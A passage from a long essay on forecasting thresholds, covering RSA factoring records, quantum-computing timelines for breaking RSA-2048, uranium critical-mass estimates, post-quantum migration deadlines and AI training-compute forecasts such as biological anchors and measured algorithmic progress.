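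Refinements of the number field sieve have since brought smaller gains. In 2019 one team factored the 795-bit RSA-240 and solved a discrete logarithm, a closely related problem, of the same size. Schneier (2019) relays in *RSA-240 Factored* that this logarithm would have taken 25% less time than an earlier 768-bit one on the same older hardware. By the usual formula, the longer problem is a little over twice as hard, so refinements had made the method about three times faster.

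### Hardware, and the records of September 2026

Factoring short numbers gives a fairly clean measure of hardware progress, because the two sieves perform about equally well at around 100 digits. The first factorization of the 100-digit RSA-100, in 1991, took a few days on a $500,000 machine. Cook's *Factoring RSA100* reports doing it in 23 minutes on a $600 computer. Factoring speed per dollar of equipment therefore improved more than a hundred thousandfold.

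| Number | Bits | Year | Method | Reported work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 426 | 1994 | Quadratic sieve | 5,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-155 | 512 | 1999 | Number field sieve | 8,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-768 | 768 | 2009 | Number field sieve | almost 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 829 | 2020 | Number field sieve | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | Number field sieve on GPUs | 13.5 GPU-years |
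| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | Number field sieve on GPUs | 30 GPU-years |

*RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that the 2020 record took tens of thousands of machines a few months. It stood for six years, until Eric Lu of Cognition factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026 with the help of the company's coding agent, Devin. On 19 September, Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, broke the record again by factoring RSA-896 with Claude.

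Neither used a new factoring method. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) classes the AI contribution as engineering, meaning the agents adapted existing software to GPUs, tuned it and ran the job. The RSA-260 project took about three weeks from first prompt to factors and would have cost around $400,000 at market prices. AI cut the calendar time by an estimated factor of four to eight. The same analysis estimates that the computing needed to factor a 1,024-bit key would cost about $30 million.

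Each GPU did the work of roughly 600 of the older processor cores. This estimate relies on Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 2020 record and told Scientific American, in *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, that he expected RSA-260 to take three times as much computing as RSA-250, or about 8,100 core-years. Powerful GPUs had been on sale for years, but no one had been willing to do the tedious work of adapting the software. A forecaster who followed only the factoring records would have missed this unused capacity, as would one who followed only the mathematics, which had not changed.

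### Grace's study of algorithmic progress

Factoring has already served as evidence about AI. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied risks from advanced AI, published a survey of progress in six kinds of algorithm, including factoring. In *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, MIRI wrote that the survey was meant to shed light on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems would rapidly improve themselves. If past algorithms had improved in sudden leaps, that would suggest that one AI project might pull far ahead of the rest.

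Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found mostly small, steady improvements in algorithms, which typically contributed about 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. For factoring, she could not separate the two contributions. The record had grown by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing used to set a record had also grown about ten-thousandfold since 1990. People had spent more on each successive number, so the growth in records reflected larger budgets as well as better methods.

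AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring*, a later revision of her chapter, found that the record length of factored numbers grew by about six digits a year from 1988 to 2009. Half of the new records came less than two years after the previous one, and the largest jump equaled about five years of average progress. The number field sieve was introduced during this period but caused no visible jump, because a new method is inefficient at first and its advantage grows only as the numbers get longer.

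A forecaster in 2009 could have extended this line. RSA-768 has 232 digits and a 1,024-bit number has 309, so at six digits a year a 1,024-bit number would have been factored in about 2022. That has not happened, and the record reached 270 digits in September 2026, having grown by about 2.3 digits a year since 2009. One reason for the slowdown is that people stopped putting much more computing into new records. The 2020 record used only about a third more core-years than the 2009 one, and RSA Laboratories had ended its prize contest in 2007. A trend in records probably cannot predict much once the people setting them lose interest.

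### Key lengths that assumed steady progress

Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), produced the best-known forecast of how long RSA keys would need to be. They calculated the key length needed in each year to match the security that a common 56-bit cipher had offered in 1982. They assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months. They also assumed that better methods would halve the work of factoring every 18 months, the rate they judged had held since 1970.

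Lenstra and Verheul's table recommends 1,028 bits for 2002 and 1,881 for 2020. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly factored even a 1,024-bit RSA key. This alone doesn't refute them, because they were recommending a safety margin, and a key can fall below it long before anyone breaks it. But their assumption about methods can be checked. By the usual formula, RSA-250 is about six times as hard to factor as RSA-768, so it would have taken some 12,000 core-years with the software and processors of 2009. It actually took 2,700. Better methods and better cores together brought a gain of about 4.5 times in ten years, whereas their assumption implies a hundredfold gain from methods alone.

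They had extrapolated from thirty years that included the invention of both sieves, and no comparable invention followed. The mistake was fairly harmless, because at worst people chose longer keys than they needed. An AI company or regulator that overestimated algorithmic progress as much might restrict systems decades too early, which would do much more harm.

### How long the plateau may last

The number field sieve has been the best general method for more than thirty years, but it is still far too slow to factor RSA-2048. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the question, estimates that RSA-2048 is 35 billion times as hard as RSA-896. The estimate is extrapolated and ignores memory limits, but the exact factor hardly matters. A factor of 35 billion is about 35 doublings, so if computing power per dollar doubled every two years, in about 70 years breaking a 2,048-bit key would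 cost as much as breaking RSA-896 did in 2026. An estimate can thus fall for two decades and then level off, and the quantum estimates could do the same.

However, the plateau applies only to published methods, and a faster one may still exist. In November 2026 Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and forge signatures made with them using less computation. 2,048-bit keys remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). Later that month Google also released six AI-written papers, which some people took for the source of a rumour that AI had broken RSA. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) explains that the papers prove how long the existing number field sieve takes, which mathematicians had previously worked out only with unproven assumptions,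 but do not make the sieve faster.

The rumour began with a blog post by Aaronson. He was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had important unpublished results on codebreaking, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), and others turned this into a story about factoring. US agencies have since said that the companies' findings affect "some cryptography currently in use", but they named no algorithm. Stone (2026) points out in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* that there is no public evidence that anyone has broken RSA-2048.

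Thirty years without a better factoring method used to be strong evidence that none would appear in the next few years. It is weaker evidence now, because AI has begun to settle problems that resisted mathematicians for much longer, including the Riemann hypothesis. The long plateau shows how hard factoring was for people working without AI, and they now work with it.

### From tons of uranium to a kilogram, and back up to fifty

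Estimates of uranium's critical mass went both up and down. Below that mass, a chain reaction dies out because too many neutrons escape through the surface before they can split other nuclei.

In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated the critical mass at about 40 tons of uranium oxide, or 12 tons inside a casing that reflected neutrons back. Peierls refined the calculation in Birmingham and also got a result in tons, far too much for an aeroplane to carry. Both estimates were for natural uranium, which is more than 99% uranium-238. They were too low, because fast neutrons cannot keep a chain reaction going in any amount of natural uranium.

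Early in 1940 Frisch asked Peierls what would happen with pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily. They calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams and suggested a kilogram for a bomb. Their critical mass was less than a ten-thousandth of Perrin's lower figure, mainly because they had changed the material. Designers reached the lowest quantum estimates of 2026 in a similar way, by giving up the square grid.

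This time the estimate was much too low. Nobody had measured how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, and Frisch and Peierls guessed a value several times too high. They calculated a critical radius of about two centimetres, but the true radius for a bare sphere is nearly nine. Mass grows with the cube of the radius, so this roughly fourfold error made their critical mass about eighty times smaller than the true value of around 50 kilograms.

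Later estimates rose as measurements came in. In 1941 a British government committee assumed a bomb would need about 11 kilograms. That November an American committee under Arthur Compton gave a range of 2 to 100 kilograms, which included the correct value. When Robert Serber lectured to new arrivals at Los Alamos in April 1943, he put the critical mass of a bare sphere at 60 kilograms. The Hiroshima bomb held 64 kilograms of enriched uranium.

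Frisch and Peierls were nevertheless right that a bomb was feasible, because their conclusion did not depend on the exact mass. An aeroplane can carry 50 kilograms as easily as one, and a rich enough country could produce either amount. They underestimated the expense. Peierls recalled telling Frisch that a separation plant would be worth having even if it cost as much as a battleship. The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion, the price of some twenty battleships, which wartime Britain could hardly have afforded alone. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about a threshold and still give good advice, if the advice would be the same across the whole range of plausible values. This is true of the advice to replace RSA, because the replacement takes years and the advice hardly depends on whether an attack needs a hundred thousand qubits or a million.

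An estimate that is too high can do more harm. In August 1945 British intelligence secretly recorded captured German physicists as they heard the news of Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg told Otto Hahn that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, but he worked out a far better figure within days. A German army report had already given a figure of 10 to 100 kilograms in 1942, and historians still disagree about how much the physicists' estimates contributed to Germany's failure to build a bomb.

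### Choosing the cases

Other cases suggest a different lesson. At a conference in Geneva in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity. Someone who wants to warn about AI will think of the bomb, as Aaronson did when he defended quantum computing, while a sceptic will think of fusion. The bomb is famous because it worked, and people rarely write histories of threshold forecasts that failed.

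RSA-129 shows that a reassuring estimate from leading experts can be worthless, and the uranium case shows that an estimate can be wrong by a factor of eighty and still support the right decision. A few cases can't show how often either happens, so they can't be used to calculate the probability that an estimate for AI is too high.

Grace warned in her survey that the algorithms people talk about tend to be those that improved fast, and that qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than those people care about. She recommended relying on problems that somebody chose before anyone knew the results. Factoring does fairly well by this test, because RSA Laboratories published its list of challenge numbers in 1991 and anyone can check which of them have not been factored. The quantum estimates do worse, since they attracted wide attention largely because they had fallen.

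Thompson and Sherry (2022), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, used 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to trace the progress of algorithms for many different problems. About half of the families of algorithms had improved little or not at all. Those that did improve often kept pace with hardware or outran it, at least on moderately large problems. Factoring belongs to the half that improved, so anyone who treats it as typical will expect too much progress. Finding out whether AI belongs there too requires measuring progress in AI itself.

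## Surveys and extrapolations of when RSA-2048 will be broken

Governments and companies have to plan around forecasts that nobody can check yet. Forecasters have mostly estimated when RSA-2048 will be broken by extending past hardware trends or surveying experts.

### Extending the hardware trend

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, tried to use data to answer a question that people had previously answered almost entirely by expert judgement. Jaime Sevilla later became director of Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, including the growth of training compute.

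They collected 52 reports of quantum computers from 2003 to 2020, using company announcements as well as journal articles. All 52 gave a number of physical qubits, and 40 also gave the error rate of a two-qubit gate. Neither figure means much alone, since a thousand unreliable qubits can be worth less than fifty good ones. Sevilla and Riedel therefore combined them into a measure called generalized logical qubits, which estimates how many logical qubits a machine could support with the surface code. For N physical qubits with error rate p, it is

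N × [4 × log(√10 × p / 10⁻¹⁸) / log(0.01 / p) + 1]⁻².

The 0.01 is the error rate above which the surface code stops helping, and 10⁻¹⁸ is the error rate they require of a logical qubit. At p = 0.001, the expression in square brackets equals 63, so one logical qubit requires 63², or 3,969, physical qubits. The measure can be a fraction, unlike a count of working logical qubits, and the best machine in their data scored 0.0063 in 2019.

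They took 4,100 as the score needed to break RSA-2048, based on a design that uses about two logical qubits per bit of the key. At an error rate of 0.1%, that score corresponds to about 16 million physical qubits, close to Gidney and Ekerå's estimate of 20 million.

For the forecast, they started with 39 reports on superconducting machines since 2007 and kept only those that set a record for the number of qubits or for the error rate. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of each set of records, which assumes that both keep improving by a fixed percentage every year, then extended the two lines and put them into the formula. To see how much the answer depended on individual reports, they repeated the calculation a thousand times, each time drawing 39 reports at random from the original 39, with repeats allowed. The median date for reaching 4,100 was early 2050, and 90% of the dates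 fell between mid-2039 and mid-2058. They summarised this as a less than 5% chance of an attack on RSA-2048 before 2039.

The lines are fitted to very few points, with 11 records for qubits and six for error rates in a typical sample. Starting the data in 2014 instead of 2007 gave much earlier dates, and fitting every report instead of only the records gave much later ones.

When Sevilla presented the result online, a reader objected that 5% was far too confident for a forecast nearly twenty years ahead. Sevilla agreed that it was not a calibrated probability. The resampling shows how much the answer depends on which machines are in the data, but not how likely the trend is to continue. His own estimate was about 10% by 2040, with 5% for progress faster than the model allows and another 5% or so for an early date within the model.

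### The requirement that stayed fixed

In the model, hardware improves for thirty years while the algorithm and the error-correcting code stay as they were in 2020. Sevilla and Riedel list three ways in which the model is optimistic about progress: it follows only the best machines, ignores the trade-off between the number of qubits and their quality, and assumes that exponential growth continues. Keeping the resource requirement fixed makes the forecast more pessimistic. There was already good reason in 2020 to expect the requirement to fall, since published estimates had been falling for years.

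Their dates can be roughly corrected for newer resource estimates. The middle forecast rises from a score of 1 in early 2030 to 4,100 in early 2050, which is twelve doublings in twenty years, or one every twenty months. Gidney's 2025 estimate of 0.9 million physical qubits is about 18 times lower than the 16 million their formula implies. That difference is a little over four doublings, or about seven years, so the middle date moves from 2050 to about 2043. The early end of the range, where growth is faster, moves from mid-2039 to about the end of 2034. The Pinnacle design's 98,000 qubits would move the middle date to about 2038, but only if chips with the longer connections it needs improve as fast as ordinary chips have.

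A forecaster in 2020 who also extrapolated the fall in the requirement would have made a different error. The requirement had halved every 1.2 years since 2012. If that trend had continued, hardware would have met the requirement in about 2033, at about 8,000 physical qubits, which is fewer than any design published since 2020 needs.

Sevilla and Riedel also gave a less than 5% chance that anyone would reach a score of 1, which they called proof-of-concept fault tolerance, before 2026. By then several groups had built logical qubits that became more reliable as the code grew, which many people would call a proof of concept. But a score of 1 requires a logical qubit that fails only once in 10¹⁸ operations, which is more reliable than necessary to show that error correction works. A hundred physical qubits with an error rate of 0.3%, which is good for a large superconducting chip, score only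 0.007. The forecast was therefore right about the score but arguably wrong about the achievement the score was supposed to represent.

*Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025) uses companies' published plans instead of the historical trend. If the companies kept to those plans, IBM's machines would be able to break RSA-2048 in 2034, IonQ's in 2033 and QuEra's in 2028. The paper describes the plans, especially QuEra's, as overly optimistic.

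### What the experts say

Canada's Global Risk Institute has published a survey of quantum computing experts almost every year since 2019. The latest, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, came out in March 2026. In it, 26 experts estimated the likelihood that somebody would build a quantum computer able to factor an RSA-2048 number in under 24 hours. Their averaged estimates were 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen.

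These ranges arise because experts choose a band, such as 30% to 70%, and the averages use either the bottom or the top of each band. The experts disagreed far more widely. Figures in Ivezic's commentary (2026), also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, imply that seven of the 26 put the ten-year chance at 5% or less, while six put it above 70%.

The top-of-band average for ten years rose from 27% in 2022 (Global Risk Institute, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary*) to 31% in 2023 and 34% in 2024 (Mosca and Piani 2024, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*), and then to 49% in 2025. Some of this increase would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind, because each year the ten-year period ends a year later. In the 2025 answers, the average rises from 49% at ten years to 70% at fifteen, or about four points a year, so the later end date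 alone would produce roughly the increases seen up to 2024.

Only the 15-point jump in 2025 suggests a real change of opinion, and even that is uncertain. The 2025 survey had 26 respondents, down from 40 in 2022, and Ivezic points out that two or three people choosing a different band can noticeably change the average. None of the 26 was based in China.

Over a longer period, the experts have become less confident that RSA-2048 will be broken by the mid-2030s. Sevilla and Riedel report that half the respondents to the 2019 survey thought an attack by 2035 was likely or highly likely. In 2025, fewer than a quarter did. Mosca and Piani attribute a dip in 2022 and 2023 to the pandemic, when investment tightened and some research paused.

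The question also covers only machines that can break RSA-2048 within a day, which is faster than many attackers need. Gidney's five-day machine and the three-day cat-qubit machine would not count. Most of the estimates that made news in 2025 and 2026 are for machines that take longer than a day, so an expert could accept them all and change their survey answer only a little.

Nobody has measured how far the 2026 papers moved expert opinion. The survey closed before they appeared, and people were still citing its figures in December. The only evidence is individual reports. For example, Ivezic (2026), in *Aaronson Warns*, relays Aaronson's remark in April that hardware experts now expected a code-breaking machine by around 2029. In 2019 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had called it "highly unexpected" that anyone would build such a machine within a decade.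 If Aaronson's contacts are right, that judgement will prove wrong just as the decade ends. However, people who build quantum computers may be optimistic for reasons other than the evidence.

### Acting before anyone has built the machine

Governments have set deadlines for replacing RSA even though no quantum computer can break it yet. Their most urgent reason is that an attacker can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

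Michele Mosca, who co-writes the expert survey, expressed the problem as an inequality. Suppose that data must stay secret for x years, that replacing the encryption takes y years, and that an attack becomes possible in z years. Some data will be exposed if

x + y > z.

A hospital that must keep its records secret for ten years and needs six years to replace its systems would finish at the end of 2032 if it started in January 2027. The last records it encrypted with RSA would have to stay secret until the end of 2042. If an attack became possible at the start of 2036, an attacker who had stored the traffic could read records from 2026 onwards while they still had to be secret. To avoid this, the hospital would have had to start in 2020.

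When the hospital should start depends heavily on how much risk it accepts. If it plans around Sevilla and Riedel's middle date of 2050, it could wait until 2034. If it would not accept even a 5% risk, it should have started in 2023, based on the same forecast.

The inequality does not account for whether anyone would bother to attack a given target. The first machines would probably be slow, so an attacker would have to be selective and would probably not choose most hospitals. But a single key can protect a great deal of traffic, and governments hold secrets that a rival would wait decades to read.

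Attackers gain nothing by storing most signatures now, so an organisation only has to replace them before a quantum computer can break them. The exception is equipment with a verification key built into the hardware, because the owner may be unable to update the key and would then have to replace the whole device. The NSA also raised this problem, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026).

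In October 2026 NIST published the final version of its transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). NIST will deprecate RSA after 2030 and disallow it under its standards after 2035. Deprecation means that anyone who still uses RSA accepts a known risk. The 2030 date applies to all approved key sizes (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*), so nobody can avoid it by switching from RSA-2048 to a longer key.

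Other deadlines come sooner:

| Who must move | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Suppliers of new equipment for US national security systems | 1 January 2027 |
| US federal agencies' most important systems, for agreeing on encryption keys | End of 2030 |
| The same systems, for signatures | End of 2031 |
| Operators of critical infrastructure in the European Union | End of 2030 |
| Canadian federal departments' high-priority systems | End of 2031 |

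President Trump set the dates for federal agencies in an executive order on 22 June 2026. They are four to five years earlier than the previous government-wide target of 2035, according to The Hacker News (2026). Then, in the first week of December, the NSA told operators of national security systems to move "immediately", as Membrey (2026) reports in *AI and encryption*. Afifi-Sabet (2026) writes in *How seriously is your business taking the 'Q-Day' threat* that so many businesses have failed to prepare that experts have begun to talk about limiting the damage.

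### Planning for an early or a late date

Gidney supports NIST's timetable because he thinks security should not depend on progress being slow. That reasoning hardly depends on a forecast, since it is enough that nobody can rule out an attack in the 2030s.

Aaronson advised leaning towards late dates when forecasting useful applications of quantum computers and early dates when forecasting codebreaking. This makes sense as advice about which part of a single forecast to plan around. A company founded to design drugs on quantum computers will run out of money if the machines come late, so its founder should plan for a date by which they will almost certainly exist. Someone who guards secrets loses if the machines come early, and should plan for the first date at which the risk becomes serious. Sevilla and Riedel's model gives both dates from one calculation, 2058 for the founder and 2039 for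 the person guarding secrets.

The advice causes trouble when people pass on the cautious date as if it were the expected one. A minister who hears "2029" needs to know whether that is the middle of a forecast or its early end. Otherwise the minister may add a safety margin to a date that already contains one.

Leaning early is also good advice only if being early costs much less than being late. Suppose replacing a system one year sooner costs an extra $1 million, and there is a 3% chance that the extra year prevents a successful attack. The earlier start is worth it if the attack would do more than about $33 million of damage. An attack on a large bank would easily exceed that, but a small shop would do better to wait until the new encryption arrives with its ordinary software updates.

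### The case for going slower

In 2024 the White House estimated that replacing public-key encryption in federal agencies' priority systems would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, not counting national security systems. Private companies have to pay for their own replacements.

Security staff also have to stop criminals who already get in through stolen passwords and outdated software. A hospital that puts off fixing those problems in order to replace RSA might protect its records from a quantum attack in 2036 but lose them to an ordinary thief in 2027. Hurried changes can also introduce new faults. The Global Risk Institute's *2023 Quantum Threat Timeline Report* recommended a transition "implemented carefully and not rushed", although the institute's surveys are among the best-known arguments for starting soon.

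The replacement schemes may also turn out to be weak. They have had far less scrutiny than RSA, and an ordinary computer broke SIKE, a candidate NIST was still considering in 2022, in about an hour. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems (lattice problems) that underlie several of NIST's new standards.

In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the standards as people use them than older attacks do, and those are already far out of reach. The new attack's importance is theoretical. If designers enlarged the schemes in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than researchers had believed. Anthropic found no better way to attack the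 mainstream schemes with ordinary computers.

The panel expects others to improve the lattice attack but does not know whether the improvements will matter in practice. The history of RSA estimates is a reason to take that uncertainty seriously, since the 2024 factoring method also looked impractical at first. Unlike that method, however, the lattice attack starts out beyond the reach of any conceivable machine.

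The Cryptography Incident Review Group still recommends continuing the transition, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It also recommends using the strongest settings each application can support, building systems whose encryption is easy to replace, and working on a wider range of standards. Membrey, whose employer sells post-quantum protection, similarly argues that the new schemes are less certain than people had hoped, but that the old ones are sure to fail once a large enough quantum computer exists. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that independent experts also advised businesses to move quickly, although they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

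The panel also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. If an organisation adds a new scheme to its existing one and the new scheme fails, its data should be about as well protected as before. The possibility of flaws is therefore a better argument for hybrids than for delay. But hybrids don't reduce the cost, and running two schemes complicates systems, so organisations whose data nobody will want in ten years still have a fairly strong case for waiting.

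## Measurements of the computing power a given AI capability needs

In 2020, the same year as Sevilla and Riedel's quantum forecast, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy drafted the closest thing AI has to a resource estimate. Both forecasts gave a median date of about 2050, and both now look too late. Sevilla and Riedel assumed that the resource requirement would not fall at all, while Cotra assumed it would fall more slowly than it has.

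### A requirement taken from the brain

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when somebody could afford the compute to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how to build such a model, so she could not count the steps it would take. Instead, she asked how much computing had gone into producing the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence.

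The answer depends on whether one counts a single person's upbringing or all of evolution. By her central estimate, a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁴ over a 32-year upbringing. If 10²¹ animals were alive at any time during evolution, each with the nervous system of a tiny worm, they performed about 10⁴¹ operations between the first neurons and the first humans.

Cotra gave most weight to a less direct comparison. She supposed that a transformative model would run about ten times as fast as a brain and have some 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Its training compute is then

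operations per second × seconds per training example × number of examples.

Measured trends in machine learning relate the number of examples to the number of parameters. Cotra called the seconds per example the effective horizon, which is how long a trainer has to wait to see whether a change to the model helped. This is a few minutes at most for a model that answers customer service calls, but it could be years for one that has to learn to plan years ahead. The computing power needed grows in proportion to the horizon, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty.

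The table combines her weights with the middle values in a summary by Epoch AI.

| Comparison | Training compute needed with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human upbringing, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
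| Brain-sized network, horizon of weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The values differ by a factor of ten trillion. The 2026 quantum estimates, which describe very different machines, differ by a factor of about 12,000 in qubit-days.

Cotra then estimated when developers could afford these amounts. She assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. She arrived at a chance of about 8% that developers could afford the computing before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

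### The objection that nobody knows the route

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, argued that comparisons with biology are no use for predicting when AGI will arrive. He made his case through largely imaginary conversations with forecasters. One is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and predicted strong AI for the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive when he had predicted.

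Yudkowsky thought this mistake was built into the method. Forecasters can graph how much computing power people will have, but not how much they will know about building minds, or how much computing power a mind would take at each level of knowledge. He argued that operations per second are no better a guide to when AI will arrive than watts. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted AI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought operations per second only seem a better guide because we know so little about how brains use them.

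He also argued that an estimate based on the most efficient method known today will probably be too high, because people seldom lose knowledge. Cotra's model did allow for better methods, but as a steady reduction in the computing power needed by the same approach. Yudkowsky expected the builders of human-level AI to get there by "some route that you don't know how to take".

He also mentioned a rule, which he credits to Charles Platt, that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's forecast put it exactly thirty years away, and Sevilla and Riedel's put the breaking of RSA-2048 exactly thirty years away too. Forecasters may be comfortable with thirty years because it sounds cautious but is still soon enough to matter.

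Not all such forecasts have been bad, however. Ray Kurzweil also compared computers with brains, and in about 2000 he predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). That date looks far more plausible now than it did then. The forecast's apparent accuracy could still be luck, since people have made many such forecasts with different dates.

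Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted most of the criticisms he had heard and still found the method useful. Epoch AI's summary likewise treats the date as a "soft upper bound", because training one enormous model is a crude way to build AI and somebody may well find a way that needs less computing power. This concedes Yudkowsky's point that the method's dates tend to be too late. A soft upper bound of 2050 is useful to somebody who thought AI was centuries away, but it gives little help in deciding whether to prepare for 2030.

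### The parameter that was wrong

In February 2026, Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, reviewed Cotra's forecast. It used John Crox's comparison of the assumptions made by Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's subsequent measurements. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, but they expected algorithmic progress of about 30% a year. The measured rate was about 200%, meaning that methods became three times as efficient each year.

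Forecasters multiply the growth in computing by the growth in efficiency to get the growth in "effective compute". The forecasts implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithmic progress accounts for a factor of 2.3 in that threefold gap. Most of the remaining factor of 1.3 probably comes from longer training runs, which the forecasts ignored.

A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate of effective compute matters. The largest language model of 2020, GPT-3, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and Cotra's most heavily weighted comparison requires 300 billion times as much. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year until 2025 and then at the roughly 2.5-fold rate her later assumptions imply, developers would reach the requirement in about 2047. At 10.7-fold a year throughout, they would reach it in about 2031. Making the requirement ten times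 larger would delay the faster forecast by only a year.

So the comparisons with worms and genomes, which drew much of the criticism, hardly affected the date. Alexander reports that keeping only the middle comparison barely changes the date. The growth rate mattered far more, because an error in it compounds every year.

Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source was a 2020 study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous 2012 program, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She also had a colleague's summary of Grace's 2013 survey. She assumed slower progress than either source suggested, reasoning that researchers could aim directly at an image-recognition score but not yet at a transformative model.

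That argument was sensible but led in the wrong direction. Alexander's explanation is that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one with few savings left to find. Using the 16-month figure unchanged would have helped only a little, since it means a 1.7-fold gain each year.

The model's forecast was also overconfident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety group Apollo Research, had pointed out that the model used single numbers for key rates when it should have used ranges.

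A commenter at Astral Codex Ten doubted that one parameter was to blame. The commenter suspected that social pressure had more or less fixed a respectable answer in advance, and that a higher figure for algorithmic progress would have led Cotra to adjust other inputs. The commenter noted that when she brought her date forward to 2040 in 2022, she changed about five things, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Someone replied in her defense that only one suitable study had existed. The suspicion is hard to test, but it applies to any estimate with several adjustable inputs and an answer that people already expect. Quantum estimates have fewer such inputs, since anyone can recount the operations.

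Crox's corrected version gives a date of 2030. It uses Davidson's model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, so Cotra's own model would probably give a later date. No one can check the corrected date yet. It agrees with what many people now believe, but that supports it less than agreement with an actual event would.

### Measuring how fast the requirement falls

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by tracking the least training compute needed each year to reach a fixed level of performance. In 2024 a team led by Epoch AI did this for hundreds of language models and found that the requirement had fallen about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, halving every eight months. Parker Whitfill later argued that the true reduction might be about a tenth as large, because the newest methods tend to appear in the largest models and it is hard to tell whether the methods or the size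 caused the improvement.

A fixed test soon becomes useless for this purpose, because models go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by putting 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. It assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty, with a score of 50% when the two are equal. Many models had taken several of the same tests, so a computer could find the abilities and difficulties that best fitted 1,324 published scores. The best fit put GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65.

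They then related a model's ability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b.

Here k is how much extra compute raises ability, and b is the quality of the methods. k was estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share the same methods and data. The estimates averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

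The figure of six is very uncertain, and it depends on which four models one uses to estimate k. Llama 2 alone gives a yearly gain of about fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Over five years, a fourfold yearly gain lowers the requirement by a factor of about a thousand, and a twentyfold yearly gain lowers it by a factor of about three million.

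| Measurement or assumption | Fixed level of performance | Period | Yearly gain in efficiency |
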